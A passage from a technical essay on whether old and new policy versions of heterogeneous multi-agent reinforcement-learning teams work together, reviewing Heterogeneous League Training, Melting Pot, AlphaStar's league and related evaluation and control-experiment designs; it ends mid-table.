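Splitting 160 episodes among three types leaves about 53 for each, with a margin of ±13 points at p = 0.5. Averaging across types gives a more precise result, which is a fair argument for it, but the result is less useful. The effects that matter most to an operator are often large enough to detect without averaging. In the warehouse, the team with old pickers scored 30 points below Ω, and the margin on that comparison is about ±15 points with 53 episodes.

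Testers can also gain some precision without extra testing by giving each type the same number of episodes instead of drawing types at random. With random draws, the result depends partly on how often the troublesome type comes up. For the warehouse team's frontier-exclusive score, equal numbers would cut the margin of error from about ±7 points to ±6.

Playing more episodes doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Separate runs can settle on different conventions, so one pair of versions might be compatible while another is not. Fu and colleagues used four seeds. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022), Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues recommend ten seeds, along with 32 episodes at each evaluation during training, 320 for the best joint policy found, and 95% confidence intervals. They reviewed 75 papers on cooperative learning and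 found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty.

If the runs' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the usual 95% interval for their mean is about ±16 points with four runs and ±7 with ten. A researcher who claims that a training method produces compatible versions therefore needs many runs. But an operator with one deployed team and one proposed upgrade only needs to know about those two policy groups, and should use the computing time to run more episodes with them.

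### Residents and visitors

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind had already built a test around majorities and minorities. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* presents a suite of games for testing how trained agents behave with unfamiliar ones. Each test scenario combines a substrate (the map and the rules) with a background population of bots that the agents under test have never encountered. Those agents, called the focal population, may train on the substrate without limit.

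A scenario marks each of the N players with a 1 if it comes from the focal population and a 0 if it comes from the background. This works like the set S, except that it labels individual players instead of types. A scenario is in resident mode when focal players outnumber background players, and in visitor mode when they are outnumbered. Some scenarios have equal numbers of each, which Leibo and colleagues call half-and-half mode.

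In one cooking game, for example, the resident scenario has three focal agents and one bot. It tests whether the focal agents' way of coordinating still works when a bot that may not know their conventions replaces a familiar partner. The visitor scenario puts one focal agent in a kitchen with three bots. The agent has to work out how the bots divide the labour, help where it can and keep out of their way.

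If the frontier policies are the focal population and the past policies are the background, the frontier-exclusive test corresponds to resident mode and the frontier-inclusive test to visitor mode. The match is approximate because Melting Pot's modes depend on the number of players, not the number of agent types. The 66-agent team with 48 old gun vehicles would be a visitor scenario, although two of its three types are new. Scenarios in the same mode can also differ in difficulty. An apple-harvesting game has one resident scenario with 14 focal agents and 2 bots and another with 10 and 6, and Leibo and colleagues describe the second as much harder.

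Melting Pot also differs in its scoring, which averages the focal players' returns but not the bots', because players in many of its games have their own rewards. This makes no difference in a team with one shared reward. More importantly, the bots are trained separately from the agent being tested, like the partners in cross-play, so a bad result wouldn't show that the agent works badly with its own earlier versions.

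In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) brought the suite closer to teams with several types by adding roles, which determine what a player can observe and do. They also saved checkpoints throughout training and tested each one alongside the bots, which shows how well an agent deals with unfamiliar players as training progresses. They didn't put two checkpoints in the same team, so the experiment can't show whether versions are compatible.

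In one set of their cooking scenarios, an agent that chose its actions at random scored better than every trained agent. The bots were competent and the random agent stayed out of their way, whereas the trained agents interfered. A frontier-inclusive test could mislead in a similar way, because a new policy that matches Ω in an old team may be cooperating well or may be contributing nothing while the old majority earns the score. Running the same team with the new type acting at random would help distinguish these cases. If the score stays the same, the test has shown only that the new type does no harm.

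Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) test agents built on language models in resident and visitor modes in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. They describe the two modes as special cases of mixed populations, chosen because a controlled change lets them attribute the result to the agent under test. The same reasoning supports changing one type at a time. If only the drones' version has changed, the change in score comes from putting that version with those teammates. Research on N-agent ad hoc teamwork gives up some of this control by letting the number of agents under test vary.

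### A fuller protocol

An engineer who has both policy groups on file can measure every mixture directly, and the two test scores then follow by simple averaging. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Fix the two policy groups, the task settings and the opponents before looking at any mixed results.
2. Run the all-old and all-new teams afresh. An old group that was picked for its high Ω probably owes part of that score to luck, so the stored figure would make the baseline too high.
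3. Run every mixed team for the same number of episodes. With 400 each, no margin exceeds ±5 points, and a team with three types needs 3,200 episodes, including the two baselines.
4. For each mixture with one new type, run a control in which that type acts at random.
5. Report every score with its margin, the number of agents on each version, and the worst mixture by name.
6. Run the worst mixture again with new episodes and report that score as well.

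The last step corrects for a bias, because the lowest of several noisy measurements is usually too low. If six mixed teams all had a true win rate of 0.8 and each was measured over 400 episodes, the lowest measured win rate would average about 0.775.

With ten types, there are 1,022 mixed teams, and the full procedure takes more than 400,000 episodes, not counting controls. An operator who upgrades types in a fixed order can test far fewer teams, since only nine mixtures occur along the way. Upgrading device by device instead increases the number of mixtures. Even the team of two drones and eight vehicles then has 73, treating agents of the same type as interchangeable, and the 66-agent team has 4,457. For a rollout like that, an engineer may have to test a random sample of mixtures, which may miss the worst one.

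## Training a team alongside its own earlier versions

If testing reveals that a mix of old and new policies works poorly, fixing it still requires retraining. Heterogeneous League Training (HLT), the method from *Learning Heterogeneous Agent Cooperation via Multiagent League Training*, tries to prevent this problem by including old policies in training. In most episodes, one agent type runs a frozen policy from earlier in the same run while the others run the newest policies.

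### The training loop

HLT trains a single policy group, the frontier. The league stores frozen past groups, at most five of them in Fu and colleagues' experiments. One critic estimates returns for the whole team, whichever mixture is playing. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. For each of 128 episodes, choose which policy each agent type will run. Either all types run the frontier policies, or one type runs a past policy.
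2. Play the episodes and record the results.
3. Use the records to update the critic and the frontier policies.
4. At fixed intervals, freeze a copy of the frontier group and add it to the league with its win rate, Ω.
5. If the league is now over capacity, remove one group.

When a past policy controls the missile vehicles, the drones and gun vehicles still learn from the episode, but the missile vehicles are part of the environment. *IB-RL* (2026) trains dialogue agents against frozen checkpoints of their counterparts, and likewise updates each policy only on episodes in which its current version acted.

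Fu and colleagues give the interval between saves in two different units. Their algorithm uses optimisation steps, but their list of settings gives 1,600 episodes. Each step uses 128 episodes, so the interval could be 12.5 steps (1,600 episodes) or 1,600 steps (204,800 episodes). They probably meant episodes, because the successor to HLT saves a group every 3,200 episodes. Anyone reproducing the method needs to know which unit is correct, because the interval determines how far apart in training the stored versions are.

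### AlphaStar's league of opponents

Vinyals and colleagues introduced league training for AlphaStar, where the past versions are opponents. A learning agent A plays a frozen opponent B, drawn from a set of candidates 𝒞 with probability

$$\frac{f\big(P[A \text{ beats } B]\big)}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f\big(P[A \text{ beats } C]\big)}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p$$

The exponent p controls how strongly the draw favours difficult opponents. If p = 2 and A beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games, it will play them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of its games.

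AlphaStar's main agents played half their games against opponents drawn from all past players and 35% in self-play. The other 15% were mostly against past players they could no longer beat and past exploiters, which are agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares exploiters to a friend who helps a player practise by exposing their flaws, without trying to beat everyone else. The full league had 12 learning agents and produced almost 900 frozen players in 44 days.

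In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues measured forgetting by each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. The average was 46% for agents trained only by self-play and 71% for agents that split their games between self-play and past opponents. Playing against old versions evidently helps an agent remember how to beat them. HLT relies on the hope that playing alongside old versions will likewise help an agent remember how to work with them.

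Favouring difficult cases makes less sense with teammates. An opponent that keeps winning has probably found a weakness in the learner, but a teammate with whom the team keeps losing may just be incompetent. If a sampler favoured low win rates, most of training could go to early policies that are too weak for any partner to win with. HLT samples all the past groups in the league with equal probability.

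HLT also has no exploiters, so nothing searches for teammates with whom the frontier policies would fail. All its past groups come from one line of training, so the league exposes the frontier policies only to incompatibilities that happen to arise as the team learns.

More recent systems still use past versions as opponents. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drew 75% of its racing opponents from the learner's history, which grew to about 55 checkpoints.

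### Choosing a team for each episode

HLT uses two samplers to choose the policies for each episode. The first picks either the frontier group or a past group. If it picks a past group, the second picks the agent type that will run that group's policy, and all other types run their frontier policies.

Fu and colleagues set the probability of an all-frontier team, p_f, to 0.1. The formula they print for the first sampler gives probabilities that don't add up to 1, but their text says that 90% of episodes are mixed. That implies

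$$P(\text{frontier}) = p_f, \qquad P(\text{past group } k) = \frac{1-p_f}{|L|}$$

where |L| is the number of groups in the league. With five past groups, each has a probability of 0.9/5 = 0.18. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses a rule of the same form to choose opponents, with a fixed probability for the latest checkpoint and the remainder shared equally among the earlier ones.

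A team with three types and a full league has 15 possible mixtures of this kind. If the second sampler is equally likely to pick any type, each mixture has a probability of 0.06 and occurs in seven or eight of the 128 episodes. The average score that training tries to raise is then

$$p_f\,J(D) \;+\; (1-p_f)\,\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{k \in L} \text{Exclusive}_k$$

where J(D) is again the all-new score and Exclusiveₖ is the frontier-exclusive score with past group k. HLT therefore trains almost directly for the frontier-exclusive test. A good score on that test shows that the training worked, and is more impressive if the past group wasn't in the league at the time.

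The frontier-inclusive test is harder for HLT because, with three or more agent types, the test uses mixtures that never occur in training. A frontier drone policy, for example, has trained with old missile vehicles and with old gun vehicles, but never with both at once.

Mixed episodes also leave less training time for the all-new team. With three equally likely types, each type runs an old policy in 30% of episodes and learns nothing from them. Only one in seven of the episodes it learns from has the all-new team that an operator would have after a full upgrade.

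Mixing can even stop a team from improving. In the earlier lever game, matching on lever A earns a reward of 0.8 and matching on lever B earns 1.0. Suppose that each agent is its own type, every past group pulls A, and the frontier agents can't tell an old teammate from a new one. If the frontier agents switch to B, they score 1.0 in the 10% of episodes that are unmixed and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.1. If they stay with A, they score 0.8 every time. For any p_f below 0.8, training would keep them on the worse lever, perfectly compatible with their earlier versions but no better than them.

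Training a team alongside its earlier versions would be unnecessary if ordinary training already produced flexible agents. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) tested a small team of drones and observers with an unfamiliar teammate. The mean reward was 175 when teammates' policies were rotated during training and 129 when they weren't, but individual scores varied so widely that the difference wasn't statistically significant.

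### Which versions stay in the league

HLT uses a filter that keeps the win rates of the groups in its league spread out. If HLT saves a group every 1,600 episodes, a league of only the five most recent groups would cover just the last 8,000 episodes. Those groups might be nearly identical, and the frontier would get no practice with older ones.

Suppose that the league holds groups with Ω of 0.05, 0.30, 0.50, 0.72 and 0.90, and a newcomer has an Ω of 0.55. The gaps between neighbours, in order, are then 0.25, 0.20, 0.05, 0.17 and 0.18. The newcomer is only 0.05 above one neighbour and 0.17 below the other, so it has the least room of the six and the filter drops it. The league leaves out the newest version of the team because it already has one that wins about as often.

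These win rates are estimates, so some of the filter's choices are arbitrary. If each rate comes from 160 episodes, the group at 0.50 could easily be as good as the group at 0.55, or better.

The more serious limitation is that Ω measures only skill. Suppose two checkpoints each win 55% of their games, one by sending the drones ahead to scout and the other by keeping them back to repair vehicles. A gun vehicle that works well with one of these conventions may be useless with the other. The filter treats the two checkpoints as duplicates, so the league is likely to lose one of them. Yet the league could keep five groups that all follow the same convention at different skill levels.

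Results from Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, suggest that training with partners of varied skill does little to make up for a lack of partners with varied conventions. In one of their tasks, two agents had to meet at one of four equally good landmarks. One agent trained with partners from independent runs, and another trained with those partners plus their intermediate checkpoints, an approach called fictitious co-play. Each agent scored 0.00 with its worst test partner. The checkpoints also made little or no difference to the worst score in the other three tasks.

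A third method, which deliberately adds partners with incompatible conventions, scored 1.40 on the landmark task but did worse than the other two methods on two of the remaining tasks, so this kind of variety doesn't always help. Teiletche and colleagues tested agents with scripted partners they hadn't trained with. An agent's own earlier versions would probably be easier partners because they share its history, but the same gap in coverage could matter whenever a team changes its convention during training.

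The filter also makes this practice less useful to operators, because it gives the least space in the league to the versions most likely to meet in a real upgrade. In the example league, three of the five past groups win at most half their games, and together they appear in 54% of training episodes. Few operators would deploy such a team; they are more likely to replace a version that wins 90% of its games with one that wins 93%. But once training levels off, the new groups all have similar win rates, so the league has room for only one or two of them.

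Weak past groups can still be useful partners, since a frontier policy that has worked with them may learn to cover for a teammate that fails. This skill helps in a damaged or badly maintained team, but it is different from being able to work with a competent teammate that does things another way.

### Information about teammates' versions

In the lever game, the frontier agents kept to the old lever because they couldn't tell which version their teammate was running. HLT gives them this information through a hyper-network, a neural network that produces weights for another network. It receives a description of the team and produces weights for the agent's policy network, which turns observations into actions. One trained policy can therefore behave differently with different teammates.

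The description has one entry for each agent type, followed by the agent's own type. The entry for type x is

$$f_x = \begin{cases} \Omega_k & \text{if type } x \text{ runs past group } k \text{ and the receiving agent runs a frontier policy} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose there are three types and type 2 runs a policy from a past group with Ω = 0.4. Frontier agents of types 1 and 3 receive [1, 0.4, 1] plus their own type. They know from this which teammates run old policies and how good the old team was. The type 2 agents receive [1, 1, 1], as past policies always do.

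In the lever game, a frontier agent with an old teammate receives [1, 0.8] and can pull A. With a new teammate, it receives [1, 1] and can pull B, the better lever. The team can therefore stay compatible with its older versions without giving up B. Its average training score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.82, which is higher than the score for always pulling A.

The constant input to past policies makes the training realistic, because a device that missed an upgrade would have no information about newer versions.

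The frontier has the value 1 regardless of its win rate, even early in training, when it may lose most of its games. A past group that won every game would also have the value 1, so the frontier agents couldn't distinguish it from their current teammates.

Because the filter keeps the win rates apart, Ω can also identify a group. If only one group in the league has an Ω near 0.4, a frontier policy could learn to associate that value with the group's habits. This would help while the group was in the league, but it could mislead the policy if it later met a version with the same win rate and a different convention, such as one the filter had discarded.

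An operator would also have to supply this description after deployment. That is easy if a known type missed the upgrade, because the engineer can set the values when installing the new policies. It is harder during a staggered rollout, because if only one of two drones has the new policy, a single entry for "drones" can't describe them both. A team with several old types might have the description [1, 0.4, 0.4], but training with one old type at a time never produces an input like that.

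### A successor for larger teams

*Prioritized League Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* adapts the method to teams in which some agent types greatly outnumber others. The new version, PHLRL, keeps the league but expands it from five groups to ten. It also keeps the mixed episodes, in which one type runs an older policy, and the description of teammates' versions.

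PHLRL's main addition addresses an imbalance in the training data. In the task with 66 agents on each side, there are eight gun vehicles for every drone, so gun vehicles can supply eight times as much experience. The largest task has 6 drones, 24 missile vehicles and 72 gun vehicles, which raises the ratio to twelve. PHLRL uses what it calls a prioritised policy gradient to compensate for these differences when it updates the policies. The simplest compensation of this sort would give every type the same total weight:

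$$w_d = \frac{N}{M\,n_d}$$

where N is the number of agents in the team, M is the number of types and n_d is the number of agents of type d. With 66 agents, each drone's data would have a weight of 3.67 and each gun vehicle's a weight of 0.46. Without some such correction, the few drones could have little influence on training.

The opponent in these tasks is a hand-written controller that, unlike the trained agents, can observe the whole battlefield. PHLRL won more than 90% of games in most experiments within 60,000 episodes. Of the three methods compared with it, QPLEX won fewer than half, QTRAN about 30% and VDN none. PHLRL also won more than 80% of games at every team size tested, starting at 32 agents a side. None of the other three methods has a league or a correction for unequal numbers, so the comparison can't show how much each feature contributed.

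All these figures are win rates, and the PHLRL paper reports no compatibility test. It also describes two training runs that differed only in their random seed but produced different strategies. In one, a small group drew the enemy's fire while the main force gathered and then attacked a weak point. In the other, the team attacked immediately and encircled its opponents. Either team could have a high win rate, but that would not measure how well gun vehicles trained in one strategy would work with drones trained in the other.

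## What the two tests showed, and what they could not show

*Learning Heterogeneous Agent Cooperation via Multiagent League Training* reports both compatibility tests for a single task, a simulated battle between two teams of ten. Each team has two drones, four missile vehicles and four gun vehicles. The drones can attack, repair allies and reduce the damage enemies do. The missile vehicles have a longer range than the gun vehicles, which can't attack enemy drones. The trained policies control one team, and a hand-written script controls the other.

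### Whole-team win rates

Before mixing policy versions, Fu and colleagues compared HLT with a fine-tuned form of QMIX, a standard algorithm for cooperative teams. During training, QMIX needs extra information about the state of the battle, but HLT was trained without it. One QMIX team received an untuned form of this information, and another received a carefully designed form.

| Method | Best win rate | Best average reward |
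|---|---|---|
| HLT | 98.09% | 1.782 |
| Fine-tuned QMIX, designed state | 91.79% | 1.547 |
| Fine-tuned QMIX, untuned state | 87.98% | 1.452 |

Each figure averages four training runs, with 160 test episodes per run. HLT leads the better QMIX team by 6.3 percentage points. With 640 episodes for each team, the margin of error is about ±2.4 points, so luck in the test games probably does not explain the lead. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because each method had only four runs and the published figures include no measure of spread.

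These scores come from teams whose members all run new policies, so they don't measure compatibility. They do show that a team can spend 90% of its training episodes with an old policy on the team and still become very strong. HLT's lead over QMIX is weak evidence that the league itself helped, because HLT also uses a different learning algorithm and a hyper-network.

The HLT teams developed a clear division of labour. Missile vehicles moved ahead of the gun vehicles while the enemy was distant and dropped back behind them when it came close. The gun vehicles held still at first, then joined the missile vehicles in a semicircle. Tactics like these could make policy versions incompatible. For example, if gun vehicles running an older policy charged early, the missile vehicles might have no gun vehicles to retreat behind and be left exposed.

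### Mixed teams against the old team

Fu and colleagues tested compatibility using past groups with an Ω below 0.90, clearly weaker than the final frontier group, whose Ω was close to 1. When the past group's Ω was between 0.2 and 0.6, the mixed teams won notably more often than the all-old team in both tests. When it was above 0.7, there was little room for improvement, but mixing caused no conflict serious enough to ruin the win rate. Fu and colleagues plot these results but don't list the mixed teams' scores.

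The gain over Ω is weaker evidence of compatibility than it looks. Suppose that the all-old team wins 40% of its games, the all-new team always wins, and the three types contribute independently and equally. Each old type then multiplies the chance of winning by the cube root of 0.4, or about 0.74, so a team with one old type wins 74% of its games and a team with two wins 54%, without any special training. If a clash between versions turned a quarter of those wins into losses, the teams would still win 55% and 41% of their games, more than the all-old team's 40%.

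The results above 0.7 look less impressive but are more informative. With an all-old score of 0.8, the same calculation predicts 0.93 and 0.86 for the mixed teams, so there is little to gain. But incompatible conventions could have taken the score close to zero, as in the lever game, and on average no such drop occurred. A modest clash could still have gone unnoticed, because the margin of error on 160 episodes is about ±6 points at that level and the average over types could hide one bad mixture.

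The cut-off at 0.90 also excludes the upgrade operators are most likely to want, from one strong version to a slightly stronger one. Fu and colleagues left out such strong groups because their win rates were hard to distinguish from the frontier group's.

### Replacing one role at a time

Fu and colleagues also ran a version of the frontier-exclusive test in which they chose which type of agent would use an old policy instead of drawing it at random. When the drones used policies from the start of training, which were nearly random, the win rate fell by 90% on average. Replacing the missile vehicles' policy reduced the win rate less, although there are twice as many missile vehicles as drones. The drones can repair and protect the other agents, which probably explains much of the difference.

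The pattern changed with later versions. Once the past group's Ω reached about 0.4, the drones had caught up with the other types, and old gun vehicles usually caused the largest drop. Fu and colleagues conclude that the gun vehicles' role is the slowest to learn and typically the bottleneck in training.

That may be right, but a drop in the mixed team's score isn't enough to establish it. The old gun vehicles might have been poor fighters, or they might have fought well beside their old teammates but coordinated poorly with the new ones. The first explanation is enough for near-random policies, but both are plausible for a past group that already wins half its games.

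Upgrading only the gun vehicles in the old team would help to separate the two explanations. If the types contribute independently and their contributions multiply, new gun vehicles should improve either team by the same factor:

$$\frac{J(D)}{J(D \setminus \{g\})} = \frac{J(\{g\})}{J(\varnothing)}$$

where g is the gun-vehicle type. Suppose that the all-old team scores 0.5, the all-new team 1.0, and the new team with old gun vehicles 0.6. If the old gun vehicles are simply unskilled, upgrading them alone should raise the old team's score to about 0.83. If it rises only to 0.55, they were doing nearly well enough in their own team, and most of the trouble comes from the combination. Fu and colleagues report the role study in the frontier-exclusive direction only, so this comparison is missing.

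The distinction affects when each type should be upgraded. An unskilled type should be upgraded early, because that helps the team regardless of which policies the others are running. A type that is skilled but incompatible with its teammates' policies may need to be upgraded at the same time as they are.

### Does HLT solve the version problem?

Fu and colleagues describe HLT as an effective approach to solving the policy version iteration problem. For the two tests to support this, four things have to be true:

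1. The mixed teams did well enough to count as compatible.
2. They did well because of the league.
3. Their success extends beyond the mixtures they practised in training.
4. It also extends to the conditions that operators face.

On average, the mixed teams did well enough against the all-old baseline to count as compatible. Fu and colleagues take the gain over Ω to suggest an affinity between old and new policies, but a skilled newcomer can improve a weak team even if it coordinates badly with its teammates.

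The largest gap in the argument is that the tests do not isolate the effect of the league. Fu and colleagues did not run either test on teams trained without a league, and they compared the QMIX teams with HLT only as whole teams. Ordinary training might have produced policies that mix just as well.

Other experiments make either outcome plausible. In the noisy drone-and-observer task that LeRoy and Kolb studied, agents that had not trained with changing partners did about as well with an unfamiliar teammate (129 points) as in their usual teams (125). This result may not carry over to HLT, where all agents of a type share one network, because those agents each had their own. When agents of a type shared a network in the drone-and-observer task, the team barely learned it.

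By contrast, *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* found that in StarCraft battles and some simpler tasks, teams that had trained together generally scored higher than teams assembled from separate runs of the same algorithm. So battles can give rise to conventions, though whether they do may depend on the algorithm. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) studied a cooperative card game in which players share information through limited hints. Separate runs of an algorithm called Rainbow learned nearly identical strategies. Agents from separate runs of another algorithm, ACHA, did fairly well in their own teams but much worse when mixed, and some scored almost nothing in any mixed team.

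All three studies mixed agents that had trained separately, so none of them shows how well versions from a single run would mix. If a team is already trained, its operator may reasonably care only whether it passes the tests, whatever the cause. But running several past groups alongside the frontier slows training, which isn't worthwhile if ordinary training would be enough.

The frontier-exclusive test largely repeats HLT's training conditions. The frontier-inclusive test has two old types, so it better tests how the policies handle mixtures they had not trained on. The gains on that test for Ω between 0.2 and 0.6 are the best evidence that the policies learned something general.

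This evidence is weaker because Fu and colleagues don't state whether the past groups they tested had been in the league. If those groups had been in it, the frontier policies had already trained with them, one type at a time.

Fu and colleagues had also trained all but the earliest of the old policies alongside even older versions before freezing them. Some of a mixed team's flexibility could therefore come from its old members. An operator whose existing robots were trained in the ordinary way can't count on that flexibility, however carefully engineers train the new version.

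In a planned upgrade, an operator could give the frontier agents the old group's Ω, as HLT does in training, but the published formula allows for only one old type. The frontier-inclusive test had two, and Fu and colleagues don't explain what the frontier agents received in it. They also didn't repeat either test with this information withheld, which would have required no further training.

The tests also used only one battle, with one team composition and one scripted opponent. Running four seeds shows whether training is repeatable on that task, but not whether the result holds elsewhere. The task is much more realistic than a lever game, with agent types that have different abilities and depend on one another for protection and repair. But if competent play by each type is enough to beat the scripted opponent, incompatibilities between policy versions had little chance to affect the results.

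The experiment therefore supports only the claim that HLT can produce policies that work in this battle with weaker versions from the same run, without a general breakdown. It does not show whether HLT does this better than ordinary training.

### Later use of the tests

There appears to be no published replication of either test. The closest thing to a later use is in *Prioritized League Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, which turns mixed-team scores into training weights. Let β_d be the average win rate when type d runs old policies and the other types run new ones, and let β_Δ be the mean of these win rates across all types. An episode in which type d is old gets the weight

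$$\frac{\psi + \beta_\Delta}{\psi + \beta_d}$$

where ψ is a constant between 0 and 1. With ψ = 0.5, suppose that the team wins 40% of games with old drones and 70% with either type of old vehicle. The mean is 0.6, so episodes with old drones get a weight of 1.1/0.9, or 1.22, and the others get 0.92.

Since the old drones' policy is frozen, the extra weight goes to teaching the vehicles to cope with poor drones. This should make the vehicles more compatible with old drones, but the paper doesn't test this. It nevertheless claims success on the version problem as one of its contributions. The passage making that claim closely follows the HLT paper and still has "xxx" where the method's name should be.

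### A control experiment

To find out what the league contributes, an experimenter could train four kinds of team with the same learning algorithm, networks and task:

| Condition | Teammates during training | Information about old teammates |
|---|---|---|
| Full HLT | One old type in 90% of episodes | Ω of the old group |
| No league | All new | None needed |
| HLT without scores | One old type in 90% of episodes | None (every entry is 1) |
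| Noisy teammates | One type acts partly at random in 90% of episodes | Ω of an equally noisy team |

The essential comparison is between full HLT and no league. Withholding the scores would show how much of HLT's compatibility depends on telling agents about their teammates. Noisy teammates would give agents practice with incompetent partners but not with earlier conventions. These teammates should act randomly often enough that a whole team of them wins about as often as the past groups in the league.

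The experimenter should compare teams of equal strength, because otherwise the method that produced the strongest frontier policies would tend to look the most compatible. In each run, the new version could be the first checkpoint to win 95% of its games, and the old versions the checkpoints with win rates nearest to 50%, 70% and 90%. In the conditions with a league, the league should never have included these old checkpoints. LeRoy and Kolb handled a related problem, unequal training time, by giving their rotating agents three times as many steps in total, so that each policy received as much training as in the ordinary team.

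With three types, there are six mixtures for each of the three old checkpoints. At 400 episodes per team, a run needs 7,200 mixed episodes, plus 1,600 for the four unmixed teams. Because the unmixed scores are similar across conditions, a difference in the mixed scores is much easier to interpret than a gain over Ω, since the interpretation does not depend heavily on a guess about how the types' contributions combine.

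Ten runs per condition would be a sensible minimum. If the standard deviation between runs were 10 points, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions would be about ±9 points, compared with ±17 for the original experiment's four runs.

A result of "no difference" would mean little if the teams never developed conventions in the battle. To check for this, the experimenter should also mix members of no-league teams from different runs. If the mixed teams do as well as the original ones, the task probably can't reveal a clash, and a different task is needed. One option is to change the opponent's script halfway through training, so that the new version has to abandon a strategy that worked for the old one.

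The practical obstacles look small. In *Unreal-MAP*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe an open-source simulation platform that includes a battle much like the one in the HLT experiment, with two support drones, four missile cars and four laser cars on each side. They ran seven standard algorithms on the platform, with at least five seeds and 512 test episodes per evaluation. For another battle with 20 agents, they estimate that a server with eight graphics processors could complete 50 training runs of 100,000 episodes in about three hours. League training would take longer, but 40 runs should be manageable. The public code framework *Hybrid Multi-agent Playground* also provides a command for running a trained team in a ten-against-ten battle with mixed agent types.

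If the no-league teams mixed as well as the HLT teams in a battle known to produce conventions, operators could train without a league. If HLT clearly beat the no-league teams but the teams trained with noisy partners matched it, the benefit would come from learning to cover for bad teammates, and operators would not need to store old versions for training. Full HLT would have to beat both to provide good evidence that practice with a team's own past versions makes its versions compatible.

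## Why a later version can fail with an earlier one

The control experiment would show whether versions are incompatible, but a mixed team's low score can have several causes. A team may switch conventions during training. A policy may have learned the value of its actions with teammates that have since changed. Training can also overwrite a skill that the current team no longer uses.

### When the team changes its conventions

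In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soup. One recipe takes three onions and another takes three tomatoes. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that settled on making onion soup. It scored well with people who also made onion soup, but it disrupted a partner who wanted to make tomato soup. If a team made tomato soup at one checkpoint and onion soup at a later one, upgrading only one cook could cause the same problem.

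In *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a related problem within training, which they named cooperative incompatibility. A method's average score can keep improving while its new policies stop working well with earlier ones.

To detect this, they save the policies that training produces in succession and play every pair. The results form a payoff matrix, in which the entry M(i, j) is the average score of policies i and j together. A preference graph then keeps only the best partnership of each policy. An arrow runs from each policy to the other policy with which it scores highest, ignoring copies of itself, and "preferred" means nothing more than that. The preference centrality of policy i is

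$$\eta(i) = 1 - \text{norm}(d_i)$$

where dᵢ is the number of arrows pointing to i and norm scales that number to between 0 and 1. A policy with η = 0 is the best partner for all the others, and a policy with η = 1 is the best partner for none. The group counts any value above 0 for the newest policy as incompatibility.

In this invented example, three successive versions play in pairs:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
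|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 10 | 14 | 8 |
| Version 2 | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| Version 3 | 8 | 12 | 30 |

Version 3 is by far the strongest when paired with a copy of itself. Its average over all three partners is 16.7, compared with 15 for version 2 when that was the newest. But versions 1 and 2 both score higher with each other than with version 3, so no arrow points to version 3 and its η is 1. Upgrading one of two agents from version 2 to version 3 would lower the team's score from 16 to 12.

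Something similar happened in an Overcooked run that Li and colleagues analysed. The run used MEP (maximum entropy population), which trains an agent with a deliberately varied set of partners and gives it extra practice with the difficult ones. After a while, many policies scored best with earlier partners instead of the newest ones. The mean reward kept rising, so a general loss of skill can't easily explain this. The preference graph shows only which partner each policy scored best with. It doesn't show how much lower the scores were with newer partners, or whether the newer policies had adopted different conventions or had forgotten how to work with the older policies.

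The group's own method, COLE (cooperative open-ended learning), suggests that progress need not produce such clashes. It repeatedly computes the payoff matrix, picks out the policies that work badly with the others, and trains the next policy with them more often. If φ is the resulting distribution over partners, the policy s in training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim \phi}\big[M(s, p)\big] + \alpha\, M(s, s)$$

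where α sets the weight of play with a copy of itself. Li and colleagues examined 50 checkpoints from one run and found that each new policy was the preferred partner of most others. Dropping the self-play term gave much lower scores when the agent played with its own copy, so a method can buy compatibility at the expense of the unmixed team. The published framework covers only two-player games.

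Preference centrality is a poor compatibility test for an operator because it never compares a mixed team with the unmixed ones. With only two versions, each is the other's only possible partner, so both get η = 0 even in the lever game, where the mixed team scores zero. A harmless upgrade can also fail the test. If version 3 in the table had scored 13 with version 1 and 20 with version 2, upgrading one agent to version 3 would have improved either old team. Version 3's η would still be 0.5, because version 1 does slightly better with version 2 than with version 3.

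The payoff matrix itself is more useful, as long as it lists the two mixed teams separately. Li and colleagues combine the results from both starting positions, which hides any difference between upgrading one player and upgrading the other.

### When learned values assume particular teammates

During training, an agent learns to estimate the value of each action, which depends on what its teammates do next. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, prove that a whole team can go wrong by relying on these values. Their paper studies changes in objective rather than changes in policy version. For example, a traffic authority may want its signals to favour speed at one hour and short queues at another, but retraining them for each goal would take a lot of computation. The system can instead store trained policies, along with estimates for calculating each policy's value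 under a new objective.

A single agent can safely use a library of stored policies by taking, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of them. An established theorem guarantees that the result is never worse than any policy in the library. Zhao and Li show that this guarantee no longer holds when every agent in a team chooses from its own library in the same way. They construct a task in which the resulting team does worse than every team in the library, even though the rewards are fully separable, meaning that no agent's reward depends directly on another's action.

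Two agents act twice, each choosing 0 or 1. Their first actions determine the situation in which they make their second choice: one situation follows if the actions match and another if they differ. Under the new objective, the rewards are as follows:

| | Agent 1 plays 0 | Agent 1 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
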